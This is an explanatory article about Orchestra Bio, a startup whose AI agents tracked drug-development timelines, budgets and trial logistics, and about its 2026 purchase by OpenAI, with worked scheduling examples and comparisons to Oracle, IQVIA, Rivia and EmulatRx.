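# Orchestra Bio and its AI agents for managing drug development, 2022–2026

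## The work of running a drug program

Drug development turns a molecule that looks promising in a laboratory into a medicine that a regulator allows doctors to prescribe. Orchestra Bio, a San Francisco software startup founded in 2022, built AI agents that helped companies manage this process by monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting likely delays. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced on 20 October 2026 that it had bought the company (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, Axios).

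The agents dealt with drug-development operations, meaning the planning, scheduling, budgeting and coordination that a drug program needs besides the science. A program is all the work on one drug candidate, from laboratory studies to approval. The example used here is an imaginary biotech company with fifteen employees and a single candidate, a tablet for a chronic bowel disease.

### From the laboratory to the first filing

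The program starts with a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. The company's chemists look for a molecule that acts on it, make a few hundred variants, and choose one that is potent, stable and easy for the gut to absorb. A small company is more likely to do this stage itself than any later one, though many pay outside chemists to make the variants. At the end, the scientists hand over the molecule's chemical structure, along with the recipe for making it and the methods for measuring its purity, which other firms will need.

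Preclinical studies, in cells and animals, come next. They are usually not very large, according to Biotility, a University of Florida program, but they must provide detailed information on dosing and toxicity. Our biotech has no animal facility, so it hires a contract research organization (CRO), a firm that runs studies or trials for a fee. The CRO reserves animal rooms and staff months ahead. It typically wants a deposit on signing and further payments at milestones, such as the first dose and delivery of the report. The report comes well after the last dose, because pathologists must examine the tissues, the CRO must write a draft, and the biotech's toxicologist must comment on it before anyone signs the final version.

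The animals need a supply of the drug, and so will the patients. Chemists at a laboratory bench cannot make enough of it, or make it to the standard that regulators require for human use. The biotech therefore hires a contract development and manufacturing organization (CDMO), which works out a production process, makes the batches and tests them. The work requires the chemists' recipe, raw materials and a reserved slot in the CDMO's plant. If a batch fails its purity test, the biotech may wait months for another slot.

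These contracts depend on one another. If the CDMO delivers the first batch six weeks late, the CRO cannot start dosing on time and may give the reserved rooms to another client, which could extend the delay to twelve weeks. The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest possible finish date. At this stage, it often includes both the drug supply and the animal studies.

All of this leads up to an investigational new drug application (IND), which a company must send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the IND has to contain animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, study plans for the proposed trials and data from any earlier research in humans. One missing document can hold up the rest of the application, which combines toxicity reports from the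 CRO, a manufacturing section that relies on the CDMO's records and study plans written by the company's own staff or consultants.

The FDA then has 30 days to review the application. It can let the trial go ahead or impose a clinical hold, for instance if participants would face an unreasonable risk or the application contains too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and the 30 days are a small part of the wait. Nguyen reports in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that, on average, more than a year passes between a company's first formal meeting with the FDA about an IND and the final submission. To shorten this step, the agency is using its Expedited IND Pilot Program to evaluate faster routes to first-in-human trials (FDA, 2026). The pilot pairs developers with expert advisers and lets them submit the application in parts.

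### The trials

Once the IND is in effect, the biotech becomes the sponsor of a clinical trial. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of the rules), defines a sponsor as the person or organization that initiates a trial and takes responsibility for it. Investigators, rather than the sponsor, ordinarily conduct the trial and direct the dosing of each participant. They are usually doctors at hospitals and clinics (the trial sites). The sponsor may also give a CRO some of its obligations, such as designing the study plan, choosing and monitoring the sites or preparing material for the FDA. A company of fifteen people can therefore be responsible for a trial in which almost everyone who works with patients or handles data forms is employed elsewhere.

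In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to people for the first time to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. For our tablet, this might take one specialist clinic and a few dozen healthy volunteers. The sponsor has to get a labeled batch from the CDMO to the clinic, book a laboratory to analyze blood samples, and compile the safety data in time to decide on each higher dose.

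Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease. The trial of the tablet now involves perhaps thirty hospitals in several countries. Each hospital has its own contract and ethics review, staff to train, and a stock of tablets that must not run out or expire, and expects payment for the patients it treats. The CRO sends monitors to check the records. Phase 3 repeats this on a larger scale to gather the evidence on benefit and risk that regulators need to decide on approval. Many small companies license or sell their drug to a larger one before this point, and then hand over the whole record of the program.

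After Phase 3, the sponsor files a marketing application. To prepare it, the sponsor's staff and contractors have to assemble the results of every trial, the animal data and the manufacturing record. Some of this material is many years old, and some comes from firms that no longer work for the sponsor.

### How long it takes and how often it fails

OpenAI says it takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to get from discovering a target to US approval. Most of that time is spent testing in people. The median time from first human dose to approval reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a large CRO that also sells industry data. IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer gave the 2024 figure as 8.9 years in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), but IQVIA (2025) had put it at 9.3 years, so the general level is more reliable than the year-to-year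 change.

The phases alone don't add up to ten years. The FDA's guide gives several months for a Phase 1 study, up to two years for Phase 2 and up to four for Phase 3, less than seven years in total even at the slow end. Part of the difference comes from the FDA's final review, from running more than one trial in a phase, as many programs do, and from idle time between trials. IQVIA found that these gaps typically added 17 months to a program in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they then lengthened by three months in 2025. Within the trials, the slow part is finding patients. O'Dwyer gives an enrollment time of 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before.

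Most drug candidates never complete development. The success rates in the table come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which uses 2014–2023 data from the commercial database Citeline. The trial sizes and lengths come from the FDA. The last column starts with 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1 and applies each success rate in turn.

| Stage | Participants | Length of a study | Share that succeed | Drugs left of 1,000 |
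|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% | 72 |
| Marketing application | None | Not a study | 92% | 67 |

That is a 6.7% chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1, somewhat below the 10% that *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) cites as the usual industry benchmark. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials 2025* (2026) gives a success rate of 36%, but that is the share of individual trials that met their main goal, and a drug has to get through several.

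Judging software that manages drug programs requires knowing why drugs fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered the published evidence since 1963 and found that 77% of failures in human trials had biological causes, such as a drug that was unsafe or did not work. Several of its authors belong to groups that campaign against animal testing and have an interest in showing that animal studies predict poorly. But the paper counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the true biological share could be higher. Better scheduling cannot make an ineffective molecule work, but it can help a company find out sooner and for less money whether a molecule works, which matters a lot to a company with two years of cash.

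There is some sign that AI improves a drug's odds of success. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that, among small companies, programs that used AI had a 75% success rate in Phase 1 over the latest three-year window, well above comparable programs without it. The sample was small, and the advantage did not extend to Phase 2. The largest share of these programs had used AI to design the molecule, so the result is not evidence about software that tracks timelines and budgets.

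### The program manager

In our biotech, one person, the program manager, is responsible for coordinating the plan. The manager maintains the timeline, tracks which tasks depend on others, and spends much of the week asking people for updates, such as whether the CDMO has released the batch or when the toxicologist's review will end. If the review will end ten days late, the manager works out whether the IND has to move or the schedule has enough slack. The manager also runs the team meeting, records who agreed to do what, and warns the executives when a delay is going to cost money or force a choice. Other people make the scientific decisions, but the manager makes sure each decision comes up in time and that they have the documents they need to make it.

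O'Dwyer argues that programs now gain or lose the most time in this sort of coordination. He says the worst delays occur when a drug moves from one phase to the next and decisions, money and preparations have to be coordinated across teams and outside partners. His company, IQVIA, sells such coordination, so he is not neutral, but its data on the gaps between trials also support his argument.

A biotech with one drug uses outside partners because it needs a toxicology laboratory for only a few months and a tablet plant for only a few weeks, too little to justify building either. It also lacks a CRO's relationships with hospitals in several countries. And since the program will probably fail, a company that hired a full staff for every stage would probably have to dismiss them. But outsourcing keeps the company from seeing the work directly. It relies on the CRO to report how many patients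 enrolled last week and on the CDMO to report whether a batch passed.

The information needed to run a drug program is scattered across many tools. The timeline sits in a planning file or a spreadsheet on the program manager's computer. The finance team keeps the budget in another spreadsheet and the invoices in an accounting system, which sorts them by supplier and date to suit accountants. Finance must also estimate accruals, the cost of work that a CRO has done but not yet billed, which requires knowing how far each study has progressed. Contracts and study reports are documents in shared folders, enrollment figures are on the CRO's own website, and the reason for last month's change of plan may be recorded only in an email. OpenAI, explaining the purchase, wrote that teams in the industry often rely on disconnected systems. That is a fair description, though a buyer would naturally stress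 the problem. Each tool suits the people who chose it, but none of them updates the others. When a study slips by five weeks, somebody has to notice and then change the date in the timeline, the budget, the filing plan and the slides for the board.

### What an AI agent does with a late report

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that uses tools and data to carry out a task in several steps with limited human direction. To see how this differs from older software, suppose the final report on the tablet's rat study was due on 15 June under the CRO's contract. It is now 22 June, and the program manager wants to know whether the report is late.

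A dashboard displays whatever the tracking spreadsheet contains. If the spreadsheet lists a report as due on 15 June and has no date of receipt, the dashboard shows a red mark, even if the report arrived on 12 June and the toxicologist forgot to log it, or both sides agreed in April to move the due date.

A simple chatbot answers from what the manager types or pastes into it. It can explain why toxicity reports tend to run late, and it can give a sensible answer if she supplies the contract and the recent emails. But finding the right contract and emails is most of the work, and she has to do that herself.

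An agent with access to the company's files searches them itself to answer the question. It opens the contract, looks for amendments and confirms the date. It searches the shared folder and finds an unsigned version of the report from 10 June, marked "draft" on the cover. It then finds a note in the manager's mailbox from the CRO, explaining that the pathologist is behind and the final report should come on 6 July. Finally, it checks the timeline, where the IND filing is scheduled for 20 July. It answers that the report is expected three weeks late, two weeks before the filing, and links to the four documents. It also drafts a message to the CRO for the manager to approve. The distinction between chatbots and agents has become less clear, because many products called chatbots can now search files and use tools too.

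The agent can also make mistakes that a dashboard can't. It might confuse the draft with the final report, or miss an amendment that exists only in a colleague's mailbox, and it would state the error as confidently as a correct answer. Even when the agent finds the date, the person who handles the company's dealings with the FDA still has to decide whether three weeks matter here, because the agency sometimes accepts a draft toxicity report with an IND if the final one follows.

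## Orchestra Bio's founding, funding and changes of product

Orchestra Bio's founders began with software for companies that work together on a product, moved on to a planning system for a single company, and later presented that system as a set of agents. Most of the evidence for this history comes from job advertisements, which describe what the company hoped to build as well as what it had built. Other websites copied these advertisements and left the copies up for months.

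### The founders and Benchling

Orchestra Bio dated its founding to the fall of 2022 in *Senior Software Engineer*, an undated advertisement on the job board of 8VC, one of its investors. Two job directories, hotfix.jobs' *Orchestra Bio* and Simplify's *Orchestra Bio*, also give 2022. A third, Built In's *Orchestra*, gives 2021 without a source, but the company's own date is more likely to be right.

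Ashoka Rajendra was the chief executive. Luma, an events website, lists him in that role among the speakers at an evening on AI agents in biotech. He was very probably also a founder, because the company's profile for an October 2025 conference, b2match's *Orchestra Bio*, gives its unnamed representative's title as founder and chief executive. There is less evidence that Andy Xu was a co-founder. Simplify's profile, which appears to be machine-written, suggests it by naming him and Rajendra as having won investors' backing in 2025, but gives neither man's title.

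In the early advertisement, Orchestra wrote that its founding team had built research and development (R&D) software at companies like Benchling and other products at Apple and Salesforce. It did not say who had worked where. In later advertisements, it mentioned only Benchling and called its founders early leaders there.

Benchling sells software in which biologists record, store and analyze their experiments. Ashu Singhal and Sajith Wickramasekara started it out of MIT in 2012, according to *Scaling Bio 009*, decodingbio's interview with Singhal and a colleague. At the time, a scientist might use five or six tools, from Excel and Evernote to specialist programs for molecular biology, Fortune (2015) reported. Much of the available tracking software suited chemists better than biologists, who need to analyze DNA and look at images of living cells. Benchling built its product around those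 needs. For example, when a biologist edits a gene in a line of cells, a digital notebook can link the DNA sequence, the sample in the freezer and the test result, so a colleague can later see which cells produced which result. Benchling has since added connections to more than 200 laboratory instruments and a place to run other developers' scientific AI models alongside experimental data.

These records concern the science. For the tablet in our example, a laboratory notebook could hold the structure of every variant the chemists made and how strongly each one acted on the target. It would not show the executives whether they can still file the IND in July if the rat study ends late, or how much cash the delay would use up. Orchestra's founders set out to provide that information. Their complaint was much like that of their former employer, Benchling, whose *Our mission is to unlock the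 power of biotechnology* blames disconnected tools for slowing research. OpenAI wrote something similar about managing drug programs when it bought Orchestra.

### Software for work between companies

Orchestra's first product was for organizations that develop products together. In the early advertisement, the company argued that biology had grown so complex that firms now specialize, and that a new product passes between startups, contract firms and large drugmakers on its way to market. It said collaborations between companies, like those on COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines, were becoming normal, but that software had not kept up and working with another organization was as hard as ever. The advertisement covered crops and industrial goods as well as medicines, a wider market than Orchestra described later.

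Simplify's profile still describes this version of the product first, listing project management, data sharing, governance and workflows across companies. Suppose the CDMO will deliver the first batch of our drug six weeks late. With shared software, the CDMO could change the delivery date in one place, where the biotech and the CRO would both see it. The CRO could start looking for new dates for the rat study the same day, without waiting for the program manager to notice an email and pass it on.

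This works only if the CDMO and the CRO use the software too. A large CRO has many clients and its own systems, so it has little reason to enter its dates a second time for a client with fifteen employees. This may be why Orchestra changed its product, although the company gave no reason in its advertisements. It is also unclear how far the first product got. Orchestra wrote that it had customers with a range of scientific uses, but it was still hiring engineers to help build the product.

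By then it had raised a seed round, usually a startup's first large investment from professional investors. Andreessen Horowitz, Definition Capital, Insight Partners and 8VC provided the money, and the company did not disclose the amount. Andreessen Horowitz already knew something of this market, since Fortune had quoted one of its board partners in the 2015 article about Benchling.

### A planning platform for a single company

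By October 2025 Orchestra was promoting a different product. In its profile for a pharmaceutical conference in Boston that month, it offered biotech companies a way to plan across science, finance and operations, and software that automatically tracked progress against the plan. The company argued that project portfolio management tools, which companies use to oversee many projects at once, only organize work, while Orchestra also did analysis that took staff weeks, such as reading scientific reports to judge whether a study had reached a milestone.

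In *Senior Fullstack Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from 23 January, Orchestra now described a platform that connected science, operations and finance. The company wanted to bring to drug development the kind of tools that programmers already had. It pointed out that a software team can release an update every day and see what happens, whereas an R&D team has to wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

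The new engineer would work on four things, including tools for comparing routes to market by time, money and technical risk. The maker of our tablet might use such a tool to decide whether to pay the CDMO for a spare batch. The spare would cost perhaps a month of the company's remaining cash, but would save it from waiting months for another manufacturing slot if the first batch failed. The engineer would also build displays showing how each team's work depended on the others', and screens on which scientists could manage their studies.

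Only the fourth task directly involved AI. It was to use language models to draft and evaluate scenarios, and to infer progress and risks from unstructured data such as reports and notes. In a companion advertisement, *Senior Platform Engineer*, Orchestra also wanted to extract useful signals from meeting transcripts.

The platform engineer would also help Orchestra work toward compliance with SOC 2, a standard that outside auditors use to assess how a software company protects customer data. Large customers often ask a supplier for the auditor's report. Orchestra evidently did not have a report when it wrote the advertisement, although it was already asking biotech companies to trust it with their budgets and unpublished results.

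In these advertisements the company said it had just emerged from stealth, the period in which a startup avoids publicity. It is hard to tell from this when it emerged, because the same sentence appears in the January advertisement, in an undated copy on the job site Teal (Orchestra Bio's *Senior Fullstack Engineer*) and in a copy of the platform engineer's advertisement last updated on 27 May 2026. Orchestra had probably emerged by the October conference, where it had a public profile. Even before that it had not been very secretive, since it had named its investors and explained its idea in the early advertisement.

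### From a platform to agents

By the summer of 2026, agents featured more prominently in the description of the product. *Orchestra*, an API Evangelist profile with a score dated 27 July, describes an "agentic operations platform" for drug development and other life-sciences R&D. The platform offered shared roadmaps for executives, program teams and scientists, agents to automate operations, and help with decisions about scenarios, plans and contract research organizations.

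API Evangelist, which examines how companies open their software to other programs, gave Orchestra 8.8 points out of 100. It found a marketing and product website but no public API, an interface that lets one program use another. The score measures the technical documents that a company publishes, not how well its agents worked, and the low result means that outsiders had very little to inspect. Orchestra's October profile mentioned connections to accounting systems, so the product was not necessarily cut off from customers' other software.

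| | Collaboration software | Planning platform | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence dates from | Some time after fall 2022 | October 2025 to May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Problem to solve | Working across company boundaries is hard | Science, schedules and budgets are disconnected | Planning and operations take too much manual work |
| Who has to use it | The biotech and its outside partners | The biotech's own teams | The biotech's own teams |
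| Role of AI | None mentioned | Reading documents, comparing scenarios, tracking progress | Carrying out operational tasks |
| Market | Medicines, crops, consumer and industrial goods | Mainly medicines | Drug development and other life-sciences R&D |

The move from collaboration software to the platform was a larger change than the later emphasis on agents, because it changed who had to take part. A biotech could adopt the platform by itself while its contractors kept sending reports by email. The emphasis on agents was about how much work staff still had to do, such as finding a new delivery date in an email and entering it in the plan.

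Orchestra's product may have changed less than the switch in label from "platform" to "agents" implies. In October 2025 the company was already offering software that read a scientific report and decided whether a study had reached its milestone, which is much of what an agent does. By 2026 a startup also had good commercial reasons to call its product an agent. Some of the original idea survived throughout. Managing CROs was still part of the product in July 2026, and the May copy of the platform engineer's advertisement ends with the old passage about the difficulty of working across organizational boundaries.

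### Money and staff

Orchestra said it had raised $20 million from 8VC, Andreessen Horowitz, Insight Partners, Definition and Haystack. The first four are the seed investors from the early advertisement, so the $20 million is probably the total for all rounds. Haystack, the only addition, may have joined in a later round or made a small seed investment that the company left out of the earlier list.

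The split of the $20 million between rounds is unclear. Simplify mentions a Series A, the round that normally follows the seed, in 2025, while hotfix.jobs still lists the company at the seed stage. AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026) reports that an investor called Atria joined 8VC and Andreessen Horowitz in later funding by 2025. That article is machine-written, and Atria does not appear in any of the company's own lists of investors, so the five names the company gives are safer to rely on.

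Simplify also mentions a debt financing in 2026, but this loan is unconfirmed. A startup has to repay a loan, but borrowing usually reduces its owners' stake less than selling new shares would. Venture-backed companies often borrow to delay their next funding round, so the claim is plausible. However, Simplify's profile gives no lender or amount, and the same profile lists Orchestra's total funding as not available.

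The company was small throughout. Simplify, citing the private-company tracker Caplight, reports that it had 20 employees by July 2026, up 18% in a quarter. That implies about 17 employees three months earlier, matching the number in Built In's undated entry. With 20 people and $20 million, Orchestra had far fewer resources than the firms that might have copied its product. Simplify lists Microsoft, Smartsheet and Benchling among the companies that could add similar functions to software their customers already use.

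### The sale to OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 20 October 2026 that it had completed the purchase, but did not disclose the price. Mills mentions that OpenAI's rival Anthropic bought another biotech startup, Coefficient Bio, in April for a reported sum of about $400 million. That figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI paid for Orchestra, because the two startups may have had little in common besides their industry. Orchestra Bio is unrelated to Orchestra BioMed, a Nasdaq-listed maker of medical devices.

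Orchestra's team and technology were to join Rosalind, OpenAI's brand for its life-sciences products. The main product is GPT-Rosalind, a language model for research in biology, chemistry and drug discovery that OpenAI introduced in April 2026. According to AiSeek, OpenAI at first restricted the model to vetted US companies, including the drugmakers Amgen and Moderna. Five days before announcing the Orchestra deal, OpenAI added a plan that gives eligible US university laboratories up to 30 free accounts for up to a year.

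Scientists can use the model in Rosalind Workbench, which connects it to scientific tools in one workspace. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, gives DNA sequencing analysis as an example. The scientist supplies the sequencing files and sample details, and the software checks them and proposes an analysis plan. Once she approves the plan, she can follow the run and inspect measures of data quality before choosing the next question. The Workbench can also help her choose a target, compare candidate molecules or plan an experiment. Companies that want to build the model into their own software can apply for API access, and OpenAI reviews the applications.

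Nearly all of this belongs to the laboratory stage of a program. None of the uses on the page involves a budget, a supplier's contract or a filing date, so Orchestra's software would add something that Rosalind lacked. OpenAI's published test results for GPT-Rosalind show improvements in performance per token (a token is a short piece of text that the model processes) on four sets of life-sciences research tasks, from 4.42% on LifeSci Bench to 53.7% on Genebench. These results measure efficiency at research tasks and don't show how well the model would keep a trial on schedule.

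OpenAI said it wanted to help scientists make discoveries and manage the work of turning them into treatments. In principle, a company could use Rosalind to plan an experiment and Orchestra's agents to work out what it would cost and which later tasks would have to wait for the result. OpenAI did not set a release date for the combined tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026). AiSeek notes that OpenAI also published no target for how much time the tools should save.

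## Planning clinical trials and tracking their logistics

The few public accounts of how Orchestra's agents handled planning are brief but consistent. Besides the tracking of studies and timelines that Mills reported, EconoTimes mentions software that showed how a change in one part of a program might affect other work, and agents that compiled information and possible responses for the people in charge. *OpenAI抢滩AI制药* (衡宇, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, describes agents that worked out how tasks depended on each other, predicted delays and their knock-on effects, and helped managers weigh alternatives. The chief technology officer, Andy Xu, who had spent almost 19 years at Microsoft, led this side of the work.

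All three articles covered the sale on the day it was announced or the day after, so they probably rely on what OpenAI and Orchestra said about the product. They don't explain how the software calculated the effect of a delay. The standard method is decades older than language models, and any planning tool of this kind would need it or something close to it.

### From a plan to a critical path

A planner starts with the event the company wants, such as the first dose of our tablet in a volunteer, and asks what must happen first. The clinic must be ready and the FDA must have reviewed the IND, which depends on the toxicity report and the drug batch. The planner keeps going until each task has one owner and a length that somebody can estimate, then records which tasks must finish before each one can start. A common mistake is to add a dependency out of habit. For example, if the planner makes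 the clinic's preparations wait for the IND when they could start months earlier, the schedule will be too long.

The table gives an invented plan for the tablet, in weeks from today.

| Task | Has to wait for | Length | Earliest finish | Latest finish without delaying the first dose | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug batch | Nothing | 26 | Week 26 | Week 26 | 0 |
| Animal safety report | Nothing | 24 | Week 24 | Week 26 | 2 |
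| IND preparation | Batch and report | 4 | Week 30 | Week 30 | 0 |
| FDA review | IND preparation | About 4 | Week 34 | Week 34 | 0 |
| Trial site ready | Nothing | 30 | Week 30 | Week 34 | 4 |

Scheduling software fills in the last three columns by going through the tasks twice. The first pass works forward, starting each task as soon as its last prerequisite is finished. IND preparation needs both the batch (week 26) and the report (week 24), so it starts in week 26 and ends in week 30. The review then ends in week 34, when the first participant can enter the trial. The second pass works backward from week 34 to calculate how late each task could finish without pushing back that date. A task's slack is the gap between its earliest and latest finish. The tasks with no slack form the critical path, which here runs from the batch through IND preparation to the review.

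A late task delays the first dose only by the time that exceeds the task's slack. If the safety report is three weeks late, it arrives in week 27, and the first dose moves from week 34 to week 35. A three-week slip in the batch delays the first dose by the full three weeks, while the same slip at the trial site doesn't delay it at all. Delays also don't necessarily add up. If the batch and the report are both three weeks late, the first dose still moves by only three weeks, because IND preparation would have had to wait for the batch anyway.

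The critical path can also change during the program. Once the report has slipped to week 27, it is on the critical path and the batch has a week to spare, so a manager who is still paying the CDMO to hurry would be wasting money.

Actual delays can be longer than this arithmetic implies, because a company that misses its slot may lose a clinic's beds to someone else, just as it may lose a CRO's animal rooms. The dates are also estimates, and tasks with several prerequisites tend to run late. For example, if the batch and the report each have an independent 80% chance of being ready by week 26, the chance that IND preparation can start on time is only 64%. Some planning tools account for this uncertainty by simulating the schedule thousands of times with random task lengths, which gives a range of likely dates for the first dose.

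### What an agent adds, and how it can go wrong

Scheduling software such as Microsoft Project recalculates the critical path as soon as somebody enters a new date. An agent is useful for noticing that a date has changed, so that the schedule can be updated.

Suppose the CRO emails the toxicologist in week 20 to say that the final report will arrive in week 27. An agent with access to her mailbox could match the email to the right task, propose the new date and have the scheduling software recalculate. It could then tell the program manager that the first dose will slip by a week. If the toxicologist would have read the email that afternoon and updated the plan herself, the agent has saved her a few minutes. But if she would have waited until the team meeting in week 24 to mention the delay, the agent has given the company four more weeks to respond.

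The agent could also suggest a change to the plan. IND preparation takes four weeks, but some sections don't need the toxicity report, so the staff could start these in week 26, when the batch is ready. If the toxicity section takes only two weeks once the report arrives in week 27, they can still file in week 30 and avoid the delay. A program manager who has prepared INDs before would probably think of this, but a language model that has read many descriptions of such filings might suggest it to a company whose manager has never prepared one.

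The recalculated schedule is only as accurate as the links and dates it starts from. An agent might apply an email about the rat study to the dog study, or link tasks that don't depend on each other. It could also count one delay twice, once from the CRO's email and again from the minutes of a meeting where someone repeated it. The software would then calculate the wrong date for the first dose.

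Such mistakes do more damage when the agent keeps working from them. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) discusses an error that began when a chemistry agent looked up whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts. Mukherjee warns that small errors like this can influence which tools an agent uses next, what evidence it relies on and the decisions that follow. In our program, an agent that wrongly moved the first dose to week 40 might then draft a message giving up the clinic's beds in week 34. The manager may not get those beds back, even though she can correct the date in a minute.

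There is good reason to let an agent propose changes to the plan but have a person approve them. EconoTimes reports that scientists and program leaders using Orchestra remained responsible for decisions. Their approval protects the plan only if they can check each proposal quickly, for instance by opening the email it came from, and if they get few enough proposals that they bother to check.

### Comparing routes

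The company also wanted customers to be able to compare plans by time, money and technical risk. When Orchestra advertised for a fullstack engineer, it listed tools for this as work to be done. By July 2026, the job directory hotfix.jobs included scenario modeling among the platform's existing functions, though such directories often take their descriptions from the employer.

The spare batch mentioned earlier illustrates such a comparison, here with invented figures. The spare costs $600,000, and the company spends $150,000 a week. The first batch has a 20% chance of failing its purity test. If it fails, the company loses four weeks with a spare, or 16 weeks waiting for another batch without one.

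| | One batch | With a spare |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | None | $600,000 |
| First dose if the first batch passes | Week 34 | Week 34 |
| First dose if the first batch fails | Week 50 | Week 38 |
| Average | Week 37.2 | Week 34.8 |

On average, the spare saves 2.4 weeks, worth $360,000 in running costs, which is less than the $600,000 it costs. It would pay for itself if the chance of failure were above one in three. But a company with only one drug may be wrong to decide based on the average. If a 16-week delay would use up the cash it needs to finish Phase 1, it may be sensible to buy the spare to avoid a one-in-five chance of closing.

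The calculation is easy, but the 20% is hard to estimate. The CDMO may know how often similar tablets have failed, and the company's chemists may know that this molecule is unusually sensitive to moisture. A language model can find these facts in the files, but it can also produce a plausible percentage without evidence. A tool that shows the one-in-three threshold is therefore more useful than one that only recommends a route, because the chemists can judge whether the risk is close to a third.

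### Hospitals, tablets and blood samples

The plan gets larger once patients are involved. The accounts of Orchestra's product by Mills, EconoTimes and the company don't mention hospital shipments or sample handling. The description below is of general practice, and Orchestra's agents may have covered only some of it.

Each hospital has to finish its contract, ethics review and training before it can treat trial patients, and in some countries the tablets also need an import permit. The trial can start before every hospital is open, but late openings still lengthen it. Suppose our Phase 2 trial needs 150 patients from 30 hospitals, and each open hospital enrolls one patient every two months. If all 30 opened on the first day, enrollment would take 10 months. If they opened at a steady rate over 10 months, it would take 15 months, because the average hospital would start five months late.

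An agent could compare each hospital's progress with the plan and point out, for example, that four Polish hospitals are waiting for the same permit. Pressing the authority about that permit might increase enrollment more than following up with the slowest hospital.

Trial-supply software already tracks each hospital's stock and triggers new orders. If a hospital's patients use two bottles of tablets a week and delivery takes three weeks, for example, the software orders more when the hospital is down to six bottles plus a reserve. But it may not show that the central depot has only nine weeks of tablets left when the CDMO has just emailed that the next batch is twelve weeks away. Finding such conflicts between systems is a more promising job for an agent than tracking stock.

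Blood samples have shorter deadlines. In Phase 1, the clinic may have to freeze a sample within an hour and send it on dry ice to the laboratory that measures drug levels. The doctors who decide whether the next group can take a higher dose often wait for those results. If they meet on Fridays and a courier delivers the samples two days late, the next group may start a week late. In a trial with six dose levels, a few such delays could add a month.

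### Oracle, IQVIA and Rivia

Larger companies sell agents for the same work. Oracle, whose software many drug companies use to run trials, introduced its Life Sciences AI Agents on 18 November 2026, four weeks after OpenAI announced the Orchestra purchase. The agents cover portfolio monitoring, trial planning and trial conduct. In Oracle's example, an agent monitors a study's performance, looks for likely reasons it has missed its targets and recommends actions that stay within the protocol, the document that sets out how the trial must run. A person reviews and approves each recommendation before the software carries it out.

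The agents use data from Oracle's own applications and from other suppliers' systems that Oracle supports. This helps a drugmaker that already runs its trials on Oracle, but it would help our biotech less, because the biotech keeps its plan in a spreadsheet. Oracle released the agents only to early adopters and published no results. It plans to add trial design, data management and other functions later.

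IQVIA, the large CRO, announced its agents in June 2025. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplied software for the system. *IQVIA and NVIDIA Harmonize to Accelerate Clinical Research and Commercialization*, Shah's post on NVIDIA's blog, describes an "orchestrator" agent that divides a job among other agents that specialize in tasks such as transcribing speech, extracting data or summarizing documents. One orchestrator handles trial start-up, which often takes about 200 days. Its sub-agents read the protocol and pick out the criteria for including or excluding participants. Shah doesn't say how many days this saves.

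She does give a figure for a different agent, which checks clinical data for problems. She says it shortens the review from seven weeks to as little as two. That is the best case, reported by a company selling the service and its technology partner, and they don't say how many trials it is based on. Reviewing data faster in the middle of a trial may not end it any sooner, since the sponsor is still waiting for patients. After the last patient's final visit, the statisticians can't start until the data are clean, so the same saving could bring the result forward by five weeks. Shah describes the orchestrator both as working autonomously and as having human experts in the loop, so it is hard to tell how much the staff still check.

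When IQVIA is the CRO on a trial, it sees enrollment figures before the sponsor does, and its agents can use them immediately. But it may know little about a CDMO's late batch or how much cash the sponsor has left. A sponsor might also want to check for itself whether the CRO is behind schedule, rather than rely on the CRO's agents. Orchestra's product suited the sponsor better in both respects, although it had to wait for the contractors' data.

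Rivia, a Zurich startup closer to Orchestra in size, raised €13 million in March 2026. Its agents answer questions about a trial's status and are meant to flag enrollment risks before they cause delays, according to The Next Web's *Rivia raises €13M to bring agentic AI to clinical trials* (2026). Rivia starts from the trial's data, including data from laboratory instruments and patients' wearable devices, whereas Orchestra started from the plan for the whole program. Rivia said biotech companies were using its platform in active trials, but did not disclose how many. The Next Web found it unclear whether Rivia could already meet regulators' demands for audit trails, the records of who or what changed a piece of data and when.

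### EmulatRx and the design of trials

Some delays come from a trial's design. If the protocol excludes too many patients, the hospitals will enroll slowly however well the sponsor coordinates them. In the Phase 2 example, looser criteria that raised enrollment from one patient every two months to three every four months would cut the total from 15 months to just under 12. Machine learning can help predict recruitment problems and compare designs before a trial begins, according to the 2026 review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*.

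EmulatRx, a research system from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, uses AI agents to help design clinical trials. The team published its study in *Nature Communications* on 7 July 2026. The system has five agents, according to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*. A "Trialist" extracts eligibility criteria, treatments and outcomes from earlier studies. An "Informatician" turns these into searches of patient records, a "Clinician" checks that the design makes medical sense, and a "Statistician" estimates how well the treatment would work. A "Supervisor" coordinates them. *TrialGenie* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by the same five researchers, describes a similar system that was probably an earlier version.

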